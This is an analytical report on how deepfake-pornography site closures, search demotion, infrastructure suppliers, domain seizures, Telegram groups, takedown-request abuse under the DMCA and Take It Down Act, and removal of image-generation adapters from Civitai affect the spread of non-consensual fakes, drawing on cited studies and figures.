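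*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, published in February 2026, is the most careful study of what happened next. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the message board 4chan. The researchers call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

The researchers used a synthetic control, a forecast built from other sections of the same site, because a simple before-and-after comparison of posts could mistake unrelated growth or decline across the whole site for an effect of the closure. They chose a mix of ordinary pornography sections whose combined activity had closely followed that of the fakes section before the closure, then used that mix to predict what the fakes section would have done afterwards without the closure.

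As an example with invented numbers, suppose weekly posts in the fakes section had closely matched 60% of the count in one section plus 40% of the count in another. If those two sections later get 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, the forecast for fakes is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800. If people post 1,500 fakes that week, the gap is 700.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other sections as if it had been the target. They then ranked the sections by how sharply each had departed from its own forecast.

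| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap from forecast | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
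| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

If nothing unusual had happened to the fakes section on Website A, it would still have ranked first of 27 by chance about 3.7% of the time. The 4chan result is weaker because there were only ten boards to compare. Even first place would happen by chance 10% of the time, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. The changes in Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" sections were well within the range of chance.

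The gap on Website A was large for a section that averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week. On Website B, the gap was only about a tenth of the AI section's usual activity.

The 4chan board is different because people go there mainly to ask for pictures. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86% were requests for fake explicit images. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals. Website A accepts fakes only of adults who are well known enough to meet its rules. But the 3,294 extra posts on 4chan include replies. At about 12 posts per thread, they represent roughly 280 extra threads a week.

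### How much the closure explains

Posting on Website A began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed. Services had until 16 March to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the start of the test back to that date, the gap was slightly larger, at 763 posts a week, and the break from the forecast was much sharper. Users may have been reacting to the British law or anticipating the American one, but the closure can't have caused the rise unless people knew about it in advance.

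The House vote and the closure came only a week apart, so weekly data can't separate their effects. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge this and treat the two as one event. The 4chan data are also harder to interpret because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April. Activity didn't return to its earlier trend until around 19 May, and some boards may have recovered faster than others for reasons unrelated to deepfakes.

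A forecast based on ordinary pornography also can't account for improvements in AI tools. If image generators became better or cheaper during 2025, people would have posted more fakes even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Growth on Website A was already very fast, with almost three quarters of all its fakes posts dating from the study period. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label covers anything made with AI, so some of the extra posts may have shown people who don't exist. Most of the rise on Website B also came after mid-June.

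The size of the increase is another reason to doubt that users simply moved. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. If every contributor had switched to Website A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts. They were probably posting more often than that by 2025, though. The study also didn't track accounts across sites, so it can't show how many of the new contributors came from MrDeepfakes.

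The evidence that the closure failed to reduce posting elsewhere is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the increase. Both concern the effects of closing a site and passing a law rather than takedown. The data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to start removing fakes within 48 hours, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites.

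Later evidence from 4chan suggests the same. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) cites Open Measures research showing that daily activity on the site's requests board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The board closed in May 2026, the month the removal duty took effect. No one seems to have measured where its users went.

Shultz also searched 160 sites for members of EU countries' national parliaments and found that those from countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed. This is a weak test of those laws, because a site outside Italy can show fakes of Italian politicians regardless of Italian law, and a law that made Italians post less would also protect foreign politicians.

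### How long other closures worked

In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA, a law that made websites liable for facilitating prostitution, and two large sites for sex adverts closed around the same time. Zeng, Danaher and Smith studied the aftermath in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (2022) and found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, adverts and visits had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction.

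Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organising harassment, survived a campaign to close it. Cloudflare stopped serving the forum in September 2022, and several other companies followed. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) reports that the forum was repeatedly offline over several weeks and that some of its activity moved to Telegram. Users returned to the main address once the campaign lost momentum, but activity and traffic were still down by about half. The researchers doubted that cutting off the site's suppliers would do much more unless someone also arrested or deterred the people running it.

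The police have had similar trouble with DDoS-for-hire services, which charge customers to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. They seized dozens of the services' domains in December 2022. Over half of the services came back under new names, typically within a day, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by Vu and others. The replacements drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures had little effect on attacks, and all the services seized in it returned.

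Closures sometimes have a more lasting effect. In *Do platform migrations compromise content moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and others followed two Reddit communities that had moved to their own websites. Both became much less active, but the members of one became more hostile.

These cases suggest that a closure works better when people have to follow a community to a new and less convenient place. When MrDeepfakes closed, its users could go straight to Website A, which already had a section for fakes and now has 2.7 million registered accounts. Viewers of Kino.to, the German streaming site, also had existing alternatives. In Britain, court-ordered blocking reduced piracy only when it covered many sites at once, and closing one deepfake site at a time may similarly leave too many alternatives.

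A victim may benefit from a site's closure even if the overall number of fakes stays the same. If her video was only on MrDeepfakes and nobody uploads it again, the closure takes it offline, although strangers are posting fakes of other women on Website A.

### Making a site harder to find

Search engines can reduce a site's audience without its cooperation. They can remove individual pages from their results (de-indexing) or move all of the site's pages further down (demotion).

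Google told 404 Media that it demotes sites with many removals against them and ranks non-explicit pages higher where it can (Cole, 2026, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*). It doesn't appear to have published how far those sites fall or how many visitors they lose. The closest figure is from July 2024, when Google said that changes it had made that year had reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fakes of a named person. Google also said that once it had accepted a removal request, it would try to filter explicit results from similar searches about that person and remove duplicates.

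The 70% is Google's own measurement, and it covers image results rather than visits to deepfake sites. Many of those sites remain easy to reach. In a study that Cole describes, Sarah Morgan, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid identified 88 sites hosting nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that 38 of these were dedicated to such images, and that 34 of the 38 appeared within the first two pages of Google results. But the researchers searched for words from each site's name or for its full address. Their test shows that people who have heard of a site can find it, but it provides little evidence of what an employer would see after searching for a woman's name.

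Demotion may do little to keep away a site's regular visitors. Of the visits to the ten most popular nudify sites, 52.4% were direct and 25% came from unpaid search results, according to ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026). If sites that host fakes had the same pattern, and demotion removed 70% of their search visits, their total traffic would fall by 17.5%:

0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175

This calculation is only a rough guide, because nudify sites sell a tool and may attract visitors differently. It also treats all visits as equally harmful. People running background checks arrive almost entirely through search, so demoting the site in search results could prevent most of those visits while barely affecting the site's income.

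Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are more sceptical about demotion, because illegal markets on the dark web have kept growing even though they are hard to find. But people who buy drugs on these markets will go to some trouble to find them, unlike a recruiter who searches for Joanne Chew's name.

### The companies that keep a site online

A website depends on several suppliers. A registrar sells it a domain name, a hosting company stores its files, and a delivery network such as Cloudflare's sends its pages to visitors and protects it from attack. Other companies provide advertising and email. Morgan and her colleagues used public web-analysis tools to identify these suppliers for the sites in their study.

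Cloudflare accounted for 33 of the 43 hosting services identified on the 38 dedicated sites. Google had issued security certificates, which allow encrypted connections, to 31 of the sites and supplied 20 of the 40 advertising services. The registrar Namecheap had sold 13 of the domain names. The totals differ because a site can use several suppliers of the same kind, or none that the detection tools could find.

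The tools can't always identify the company that stores the files. When a site uses Cloudflare's network, an outsider usually sees Cloudflare's address instead of the host server's. So Cloudflare may have been relaying pages for many of these sites while another company stored the images. Cloudflare also often gets certificates from Google for its customers, so Google may have had no direct dealings with some of the 31 sites.

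Each of a site's suppliers can do something different. Only the site's operator or the company storing the files can delete them. Cloudflare could stop serving a site, which would make it slower and easier to attack, but the operator could look for a replacement. An advertising company can reduce the site's income, and a registrar can disable its domain name. Payment companies can also apply pressure, mostly on sites that sell something.

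Suppliers have seldom used this power voluntarily. Novaknown notes that Cloudflare reported no voluntary terminations of domains in the first half of 2025, compared with 1,475 over child sexual abuse material. Google told Cole that its rules prohibit advertising on such sites but that it couldn't investigate without their names. WordPress, whose software many of the sites use, replied that anyone can install the software for free and that it has no control over what users publish. The distinction between providing software and hosting sites is fair, although Farid pointed out that a related company, WordPress.com, does host websites.

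Some sites have prepared for the loss of a supplier. Website A has several copies at different addresses, with records that point to Belize. It uses multiple registrars and keeps changing the companies that direct visitors to it. If one company refused to serve Website A, the interruption would probably be brief. MrDeepfakes was apparently less well prepared.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it. Its dispute with 4chan so far shows how slow enforcement against a foreign site can be. Ofcom fined 4chan, which then challenged Ofcom's authority.

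### Seizing the domain

US authorities went further in June 2026 by seizing CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. This was the first time prosecutors had used the Take It Down Act to seize a domain, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. In a domain seizure, a judge issues a warrant, and the company that manages the domain name redirects visitors to a police notice without needing the operator's consent.

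CFAKE had been online since 2007, about ten years before the word "deepfake" came into use. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) counted more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, or about 22 items per person, with about 50 new items a day and nearly 4 million views a month. To clear the site through takedown notices, victims would have had to report every item to an operator who didn't take complaints seriously. TechSpot reports that in the site's terms, the operator invited any unhappy celebrity to get in touch, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when nearly every other famous woman was on the site too.

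After a tip from Italian police, US authorities seized the site's server and passed it to authorities in Paris in May. On 10 June, French police arrested a 47-year-old computer specialist in Nice who was suspected of running the site. They also seized cryptocurrency worth €48,521, which prosecutors described as advertising income. That is a small sum for such a busy site, but the suspect may already have spent or hidden the rest.

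Prosecutors charged CFAKE's suspected administrator with running a platform that enables illegal transactions, which carries up to seven years in prison, and with complicity in distributing deepfakes. The court scheduled his trial for 7 July, but the outcome does not appear to have been widely reported. No one has reported that CFAKE has returned. Authorities held both him and the server, so a quick return was less likely than it was for the DDoS services, though former users may have kept copies.

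In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had seized 12 more domains, which had shown fakes of about 1,200 people. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that the office didn't release the sites' names and that District Attorney Alvin Bragg declined to say whether arrests would follow. Without the names, outsiders can't check whether the sites have reopened elsewhere.

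Shultz gives early evidence of how much these seizures helped. His search in July found 147 national politicians who appeared in deepfake pornography or whose names were linked to it. Before he published the results, the Manhattan office seized eight of the domains he had searched. He says this ended the exposure of 19 politicians, or about 13%. Some of that exposure may have continued, because Google still listed 47 records from another seized domain more than a month after the authorities took it.

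Nobody seems to have done a study like Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's on the 2026 seizures, so it is too early to know whether people have posted more on the sites that remain.

### Telegram and private groups

Some of the activity may have moved to places that researchers can't easily observe. The messaging app Telegram has public channels that anyone can find and private groups that people usually join by invitation. Nobody appears to have measured how many deepfakes circulate in the private groups. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts only on websites, so they would have missed any users who went from MrDeepfakes to Telegram. Shultz believes deepfake producers have "moved into the shadows" since the recent closures, but he too searched only public sites.

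A move to private groups would help some victims and harm others. Search engines can't list what is in a private group, so fewer casual viewers would see fakes of a celebrity, and a victim's employer would be unlikely to come across them. A student whose classmates share fakes of her in a group chat would be worse off, since she may never get the evidence she needs to report them.

Telegram is technically able to remove this material because it stores ordinary group messages on its own servers. Until September 2024, however, it told users that it did not process requests about private chats and groups. It dropped that statement shortly after French authorities arrested its founder, Pavel Durov. Also that September, during a public outcry over groups sharing deepfakes of South Korean students and teachers, Telegram apologised to South Korea's media regulator and deleted 25 items the regulator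 had reported.

In January 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of the leader of a Telegram sexual abuse ring with 234 victims, after Telegram gave them user data for the first time. Police can go undercover in a group or get a suspect's details from Telegram, but a victim who wants to send a notice usually needs a group member to tell her about the material and pass on the link.

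## How much lawful material is removed by mistake or abuse?

Estimates of how often takedown requests are faulty range from 4% to 70%, depending on who sent the requests and what counts as a fault. All of these estimates are for copyright notices, which researchers have been able to read. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for intimate images.

### False complaints as a test

In 2003 researchers at Oxford posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on a British website and an American one. Mill had been dead for 130 years, but they wrote anonymously to both hosts and claimed that the text was still in copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for the sworn declaration that a DMCA notice must contain. The researchers were unwilling to commit perjury, so the text stayed up.

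The researchers concluded that it was much easier to get a page removed in Britain. Moore and Clayton suspect that the difference would have disappeared if the researchers had been willing to make a false declaration under oath. Someone who wants a competitor's page removed may be willing to do so.

In 2004 a Dutch project posted a text from 1871 on web space at ten Dutch hosting companies, then complained about it on behalf of an invented copyright owner. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) reports that the text was by Multatuli, one of the most famous authors in the Netherlands, and that the page stated it was out of copyright. Seven of the ten companies still removed it, taking between three hours and three days. Some had lost the first complaint and acted only on a second.

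Moore and Clayton object that no uploader contested the removal in either test. A host might have restored the text as soon as its customer explained the mistake. The tests therefore show that hosts often accepted a stranger's claim, but not how long lawful material stays down when its owner complains. The tests also covered only 12 hosts, more than 20 years ago.

### Faulty copyright requests

The best-known study of real requests appears in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). It used a random sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that the Lumen archive received over six months in 2013, nearly all of them addressed to Google's web search. Graduate law students helped check each request by hand. A second sample of 1,732 requests concerned only Google Image Search.

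The researchers called a request questionable if the page might not match the work in question or the notice might not identify the work clearly enough. They also included requests that might really be about privacy or defamation, and requests to remove possible fair use, an American exception to copyright that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

| Sample | Typical sender | Questionable requests |
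|---|---|---|
| Web search | Automated system working for a large copyright owner | About 30% |
| Image Search, all requests | Individual or small business | 70% |
| Image Search, without the most prolific sender | Individual or small business | 36.8% |

One person sent 53% of the Image Search requests, and all of hers were probably invalid. Her requests account for most of the difference between the two samples, because without them the share of Image Search requests that were probably invalid drops from about 70% to 36.8%. The peer-reviewed version, *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), gives almost the same overall rates, 31% and 70%.

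Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called the study a policy piece "masquerading as an independent study". Google was one of its two funders, although neither saw the results before publication. Their more useful criticisms concern the 30%. About a quarter of it (7.3% of all requests) is possible fair use, which may not be lawful. Only 4.2% of requests clearly targeted the wrong material, and Madigan and Hartline think even that figure includes some ambiguous cases. The largest group, 15.4%, didn't properly identify the work or the copy, but Madigan and Hartline reply that Google evidently had no trouble finding the pages, because it complied with nearly all requests.

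The last point is weaker than the others. A notice that gives a web address lets Google delete the link, but Google can't tell whether the complaint is justified if it doesn't know which work the sender means. Still, Madigan and Hartline are right that 30% is much too high an estimate of wrongful removals. About two thirds of the web search requests targeted torrent and file-search sites, where most of the links probably led to pirated copies. The 4.2% is closer to a rate of plain error, and it would still mean about 4.5 million bad requests in six months.

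The Image Search requests did more damage to ordinary speech because they mostly targeted blogs, social media and personal websites. Fiala and Husovec report that Google removed 58.8% of the links in that sample. Only about 30% of the requests raised no doubts. Even if Google granted all of those, about half of its removals must have come from questionable requests.

Victims of intimate deepfakes may make fewer mistakes than the individuals who sent notices in the Image Search sample, though both groups have little legal experience. A common mistake in that sample was to use a copyright form for a complaint about something else, because people had few other ways to get a picture removed. A law written for intimate images should make that mistake less common.

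### Why hosts remove too much

Fiala and Husovec recreated the host's decision in a laboratory at Tilburg University, with 148 students who played for money. One student in each pair played the host and the other played the uploader, although the instructions called them only A and B. In each round:

1. The host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" meant removing the uploader's material and "no" meant keeping it. Half the mazes had a solution.
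2. A removal cost the uploader four of her ten tokens and cost the host nothing, even if it was wrong.
3. Wrongly keeping something raised the host's risk of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds by ten percentage points.
4. The uploader could pay two tokens to object, but the objection had only a 25% chance of reaching the host.

In the last 15 rounds, hosts got 42% of their decisions wrong, and 72% of those mistakes were removals. They removed about 57% of the material they should have kept. Both the error rate and the share of mistakes that were removals had been lower in the first 15 rounds, so hosts apparently learned that removal was safer. Uploaders learned to object less, contesting 20% of removals early on and 12% later.

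The researchers then let some of the uploaders appeal to an outside body for a fee of five tokens. If the uploader won, the host had to restore the material and compensate her. The share of cases that ended correctly rose from 58% to 75%. Hosts removed less lawful material when they knew uploaders could appeal, but they also kept somewhat more material that they should have removed, so their first decisions were not significantly more accurate overall. Most of the improvement came from the appeals themselves.

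The experiment's design partly produced this result, because the software that played the appeal body never made a mistake. The experiment also made half of the complaints false, far more than a platform would normally expect, and no player played a victim whose picture stayed online. It also left out the risk that real hosts can lose customers by deleting too much. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to one-sided penalties than of how much lawful material real hosts delete.

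The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets uploaders take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body, but that body's decisions don't bind the platform.

### Disputed claims on YouTube

YouTube publishes more about mistakes than most platforms. Its Content ID system made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them (0.51%) and won 67% of those disputes. They also won 75% of the appeals they filed after losing a dispute.

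The first-round wins come to about 8.7 million claims, or one in 290. The true error rate could be lower, because an uploader wins if the copyright owner withdraws the claim or doesn't reply within 30 days, and some owners may let a valid claim lapse when the video isn't worth the trouble. It could also be higher, because many uploaders never dispute a wrong claim. EFF, commenting on similar figures from 2021, argued that unhappy users can't leave in protest because YouTube has no real rival. Owners usually take the advertising revenue instead of blocking the video, so most of these mistakes cost the uploader money but don't remove anything.

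One bad reference file can cause many wrong claims. YouTube describes a news channel that added NASA's public footage of a Mars rover to the copyright-matching system, which then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

YouTube's public web form is closer to ordinary notice-and-takedown, and people abuse it more. In 2025 YouTube's reviewers rejected more than 6% of removal requests sent through the form as probably false claims of ownership. That figure excludes any false claims they missed. Uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of the removals that went through. Many of these counter-notices probably failed, because YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of those it received in the second half of 2023. It rejected some for bad reasoning, such as "I gave credit to the copyright owner", and others because the uploader hadn't given an address.

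YouTube says abusers include businesses attacking competitors and people trying to remove criticism. Elsewhere, a false notice briefly suppressed an article about a search-marketing firm, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026). In *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* (2026), Butler accuses politicians of using copyright notices to remove critical news from search results.

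*Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, by Van der Sar, describes a lawsuit in which a Miami seller of dog photo books alleges that a rival hired someone to get its Meta accounts banned. The contractor allegedly sent takedown notices in the bookseller's own name, then offered to withdraw them and identify his client if the bookseller took its pages down for 30 hours so that he could get paid.

### The dispute over the Take It Down Act

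Critics fear that people will abuse the Take It Down Act in the same ways as the DMCA, and with less risk. The DMCA requires a sworn statement and makes people who knowingly lie liable for damages. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow, points out in Techdirt that the newer law has no penalty for requests made in bad faith and doesn't require platforms to let uploaders appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made similar objections before Congress passed the Act, and warned that platforms would rely on automated filters to meet the deadline.

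The strongest part of their case concerns the platform's incentives. Suppose a moderator is 95% sure that a reported picture is lawful, and the FTC pursues one ignored request in a thousand. With a maximum penalty of $53,088, keeping the picture has an expected cost of up to

0.05 × 0.001 × $53,088 = $2.65

That is very little, but it may be more than the platform will ever earn from the post, and paying someone to investigate would cost even more. Deleting the picture costs almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

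Pfefferkorn is also worried about who enforces the law. President Trump promised to use it against unflattering posts about himself, and she describes the FTC's leaders as hostile to pornography and to LGBTQ people. She expects queer and transgender people and sex workers to face the greatest risk. A stalker could get videos that a performer legally posted of herself taken down by claiming to be her.

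Supporters answer that slow removal also harms people. Much of a post's audience sees it in the first hours, and a woman can't make those viewers forget it, whereas a platform can restore a lawful nude it deleted by mistake. Supporters add that intimate images rarely contribute to public debate, so removing one by mistake usually does less harm than deleting a news report. Pfefferkorn herself thinks the removal duty could do a lot of good, because the victims she has studied fear that anyone who looks them up will find the images.

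The Take It Down Act's narrow subject also makes some kinds of abuse harder. A false copyright claim against a news article can look plausible, since a moderator may not know who wrote it first. Someone misusing the Act against the same article would have to claim that it contained an intimate picture of them, which a moderator could quickly see was false. This protection requires someone to check the material, and it doesn't help lawful sexual material, so Pfefferkorn is probably right about who faces the greatest risk.

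In rare cases, a sexual picture can be evidence of a politician's misconduct. The criminal part of the Act exempts matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exemption.

No confirmed case of someone abusing the Act's removal process appears to have become public since May 2026. That is mildly reassuring, given that critics predicted rampant abuse, but such cases are hard to discover because the Act doesn't require platforms to tell uploaders why a post was removed or to keep a public record of requests.

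### What a reviewer has to decide

Reviewers can often check a copyright complaint by comparing the reported copy with the original, but they may not be able to judge a complaint about a generated picture of a person from the picture alone.

Reviewers may be unable to tell who a fake shows. A face may resemble several people, and an invented person may look like a real one by coincidence. The reviewer may have only a complainant's name and signature as evidence. Asking complainants for a passport would expose more impostors, but it would also deter some of the victims the law is meant to help.

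The reviewer must then judge whether that person consented. This may be easier for sexual deepfakes than for real photographs, because few people agree to appear in a deepfake. A platform that presumed no consent would seldom be wrong, provided the picture really was a fake. But as fakes improve, they become harder to tell from a performer's own video. A classifier can help sort fake from real, but it also raises false alarms.

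Satire is the hardest case. In July 2025 the animated series *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic fake video of President Trump walking naked through a desert. Most viewers would have recognised it as political mockery, but it was also a generated nude of a real person who had not agreed to it. If a fan posted the clip and Trump asked for its removal, a cautious platform might delete it, since the removal duty doesn't exempt satire. A court might later find that the First Amendment protects the clip, but the platform would have to decide long before then.

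Platforms have little reason to study such cases closely. Erickson and Kretschmer (2018) followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube between 2012 and 2016. According to Fiala and Husovec's summary, the copyright owners' wishes affected how many were taken down, but changes in whether the law allowed parody did not.

### Possible remedies

Penalties are the most obvious remedy for false requests, but people still send YouTube false claims even though they risk paying damages under the DMCA. A victim of a false notice has to find the sender, who may have used an invented name or live abroad, and prove that the sender knew the claim was false. Urban and colleagues recommend changing the rules on misrepresentation and damages. For intimate images, a penalty would have to cover only deliberate lies, such as pretending to be the person shown. A woman who mistakes a picture of someone else for one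 of herself shouldn't have to fear a fine, and a heavy general penalty might discourage people who already hesitate to report.

A right to have material restored would help more uploaders, but copying the DMCA's version would be a mistake. Madigan and Hartline complain that a counter-notice forces copyright owners to choose between an expensive lawsuit and continued infringement. An abuser could file one to make the woman in his pictures choose between suing him and leaving them online. A counter-notice also requires the uploader's name and address, which a performer who works under a pseudonym may be afraid to give to a stranger who has just reported her.

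The delay can matter for political speech too. Wendy Seltzer, who founded the archive now called Lumen, describes a complaint that John McCain's presidential campaign made in October 2008 after YouTube removed some of its videos. YouTube insisted on waiting 10 to 14 business days before restoring them, although the election was about three weeks away.

For intimate images, it would be better to remove the picture first and review the decision quickly while the picture stays down. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, 6% are false, as on YouTube's form, and a proper check takes three days. Checking before removal would leave the 940 correctly reported pictures up for a combined 2,820 extra days, while removing first would keep the 60 lawful pictures down for a combined 180 days. The advantage would shrink if false requests became common or if the check mostly repeated the first decision.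 An outside body like the one in the Tilburg experiment could hear the remaining disputes, preferably without giving either side the other's address.

Published data would show whether any of this is necessary. Pfefferkorn wants platforms to report how many requests they receive and reject, and how many removals they later reverse. She also asks for the names of companies that send requests on other people's behalf. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, Branum (2025) also calls for more openness about complaints and argues that false requests could damage the Act's credibility as a remedy for victims.

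A low number of reversals could mean that a platform seldom makes mistakes or that it ignores appeals. Urban and colleagues could check copyright requests only because the Lumen archive held them. A similar archive of intimate images would repeat the harm to the people in them, so a regulator would need a more private method, such as letting vetted researchers check a random sample of requests on the platform's premises.

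## What happens when a generative model or tool is taken down?

Deleting a fake doesn't affect the software that made it, so websites have sometimes removed the software as well. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image-generation models, banned files designed to generate pictures of real people, then deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had already saved many of the files, and they uploaded more than 5,000 to another site under names such as "Test model".

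### What there is to remove

To make fakes on a home computer, a person needs the weights of a base model and the code to run it. The weights are the numbers, often billions, that a developer sets by training a general image model on pictures from the web. Many people also use an adapter, a small file that lets the base model depict a new subject, such as one woman's face.

| Part | Where people usually get it | What still works after its removal |
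|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Hugging Face or Civitai | Downloaded copies and any models built from them |
| Adapter | Civitai or Hugging Face | Downloaded copies, used with a compatible base model |
| Code | GitHub | Downloaded copies and any that other users have posted |
| Training data | Hugging Face or the project's own site | Downloaded copies and every model already trained on it |

Most adapters are of a type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of the base model contains a grid of numbers, W. Training a LoRA leaves W unchanged and produces two much thinner grids, B and A. When the model runs, the software uses

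W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold only 32,000. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 adapters from a large hosting platform for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, and rank 16 was the most common setting. An adapter may be only a few megabytes, so it is easy to send in a chat message.

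A downloaded model can run without contacting the site it came from, so its user can keep generating pictures with the computer offline. If Ron used an adapter to make his fakes of Joanne Chew, deleting a public copy would not have affected his own.

It is also unclear whether takedown law covers these files. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule applies to "intimate visual depictions", and a hosting site could argue that an adapter isn't one. American and British guidance treats data that can be converted into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, so people can't evade the law by putting pictures in zip files. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, doubt that this reasoning extends easily to models, because a zip file reproduces a particular picture, whereas a model can generate countless new ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers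 tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated training images from a model and found only 109 near copies. Adapters may memorise more, because people train them on so few pictures, but they have been studied less.

### What 15 million downloads mean for removal

The best count of public deepfake models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14,908,183 downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% of the models had a LoRA tag. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 33,804 adapters that carried Civitai's own label for real people, or 15% of all adapters on the site. The two counts are close, but both depend on labels, so they would miss an adapter whose uploader had hidden its purpose.

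Anyone with a single surviving copy of a deleted model can put it back online. People downloaded each "Celebrity" model an average of 433 times. Even if 99% of those files no longer existed, about 149,000 copies would remain, or more than four per model. The download counts don't show how many people have the files, since one person may download dozens.

Removal can still prevent future downloads. Models were downloaded about 570,000 times a month on average over those 26 months. The 100 most popular models accounted for only about 10% of downloads, so a site would have to remove far more than those to prevent most downloads.

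Hawkins and colleagues checked 2,083 deepfake models by hand and found that 96% depicted women. Most targets were famous, but one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The tags don't show how many people used the models for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 4,998 of the models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw". They had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, though it did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. People depicted could ask Civitai to remove their likeness, but they first had to know that the model existed.

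### Requests for pay

Civitai also let users post bounties, which offered other users the site's virtual currency for making models and images. Soon after the feature launched, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty that targeted a private person with no significant online presence.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for a LoRA, a tool the buyer could reuse, rather than a single picture. The paper identifies 323 requests (6.7%) for deepfakes, 289 of which targeted women.

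Civitai displayed a notice on some requests involving real people. The notice said users could make only non-sexual images for non-commercial use, and it gave the person depicted a way to ask for the request's removal.

| Deepfake requests | Number | Share with the notice | Number without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-explicit | 299 | 85.6% | 43 |
| Explicit | 24 | 58.3% | 10 |

The notice was therefore missing most often where a victim had the most reason to complain. The 58.3% is based on only 24 explicit requests, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 39% to 76%. Ghosh and colleagues may also have missed some explicit requests, because they used only titles and descriptions to find deepfakes among the sexual requests. The AI model they used for sorting refused to process the most explicit pictures.

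The 299 non-explicit requests may still be harmful, because the label mainly reflects the example pictures and wording in the request. A buyer who receives an adapter of an actress can use it to make sexual images at home.

In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people. Users kept posting such requests, and Ghosh and colleagues could still find them on the site when they wrote their paper.

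### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Pressure from payment companies limited content depicting real people on Civitai, which the site's own rules had failed to do. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai responded by stopping creators from earning money on real people's likenesses and making such content harder to find. Civitai still lost its card processor later and had to pause card payments from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

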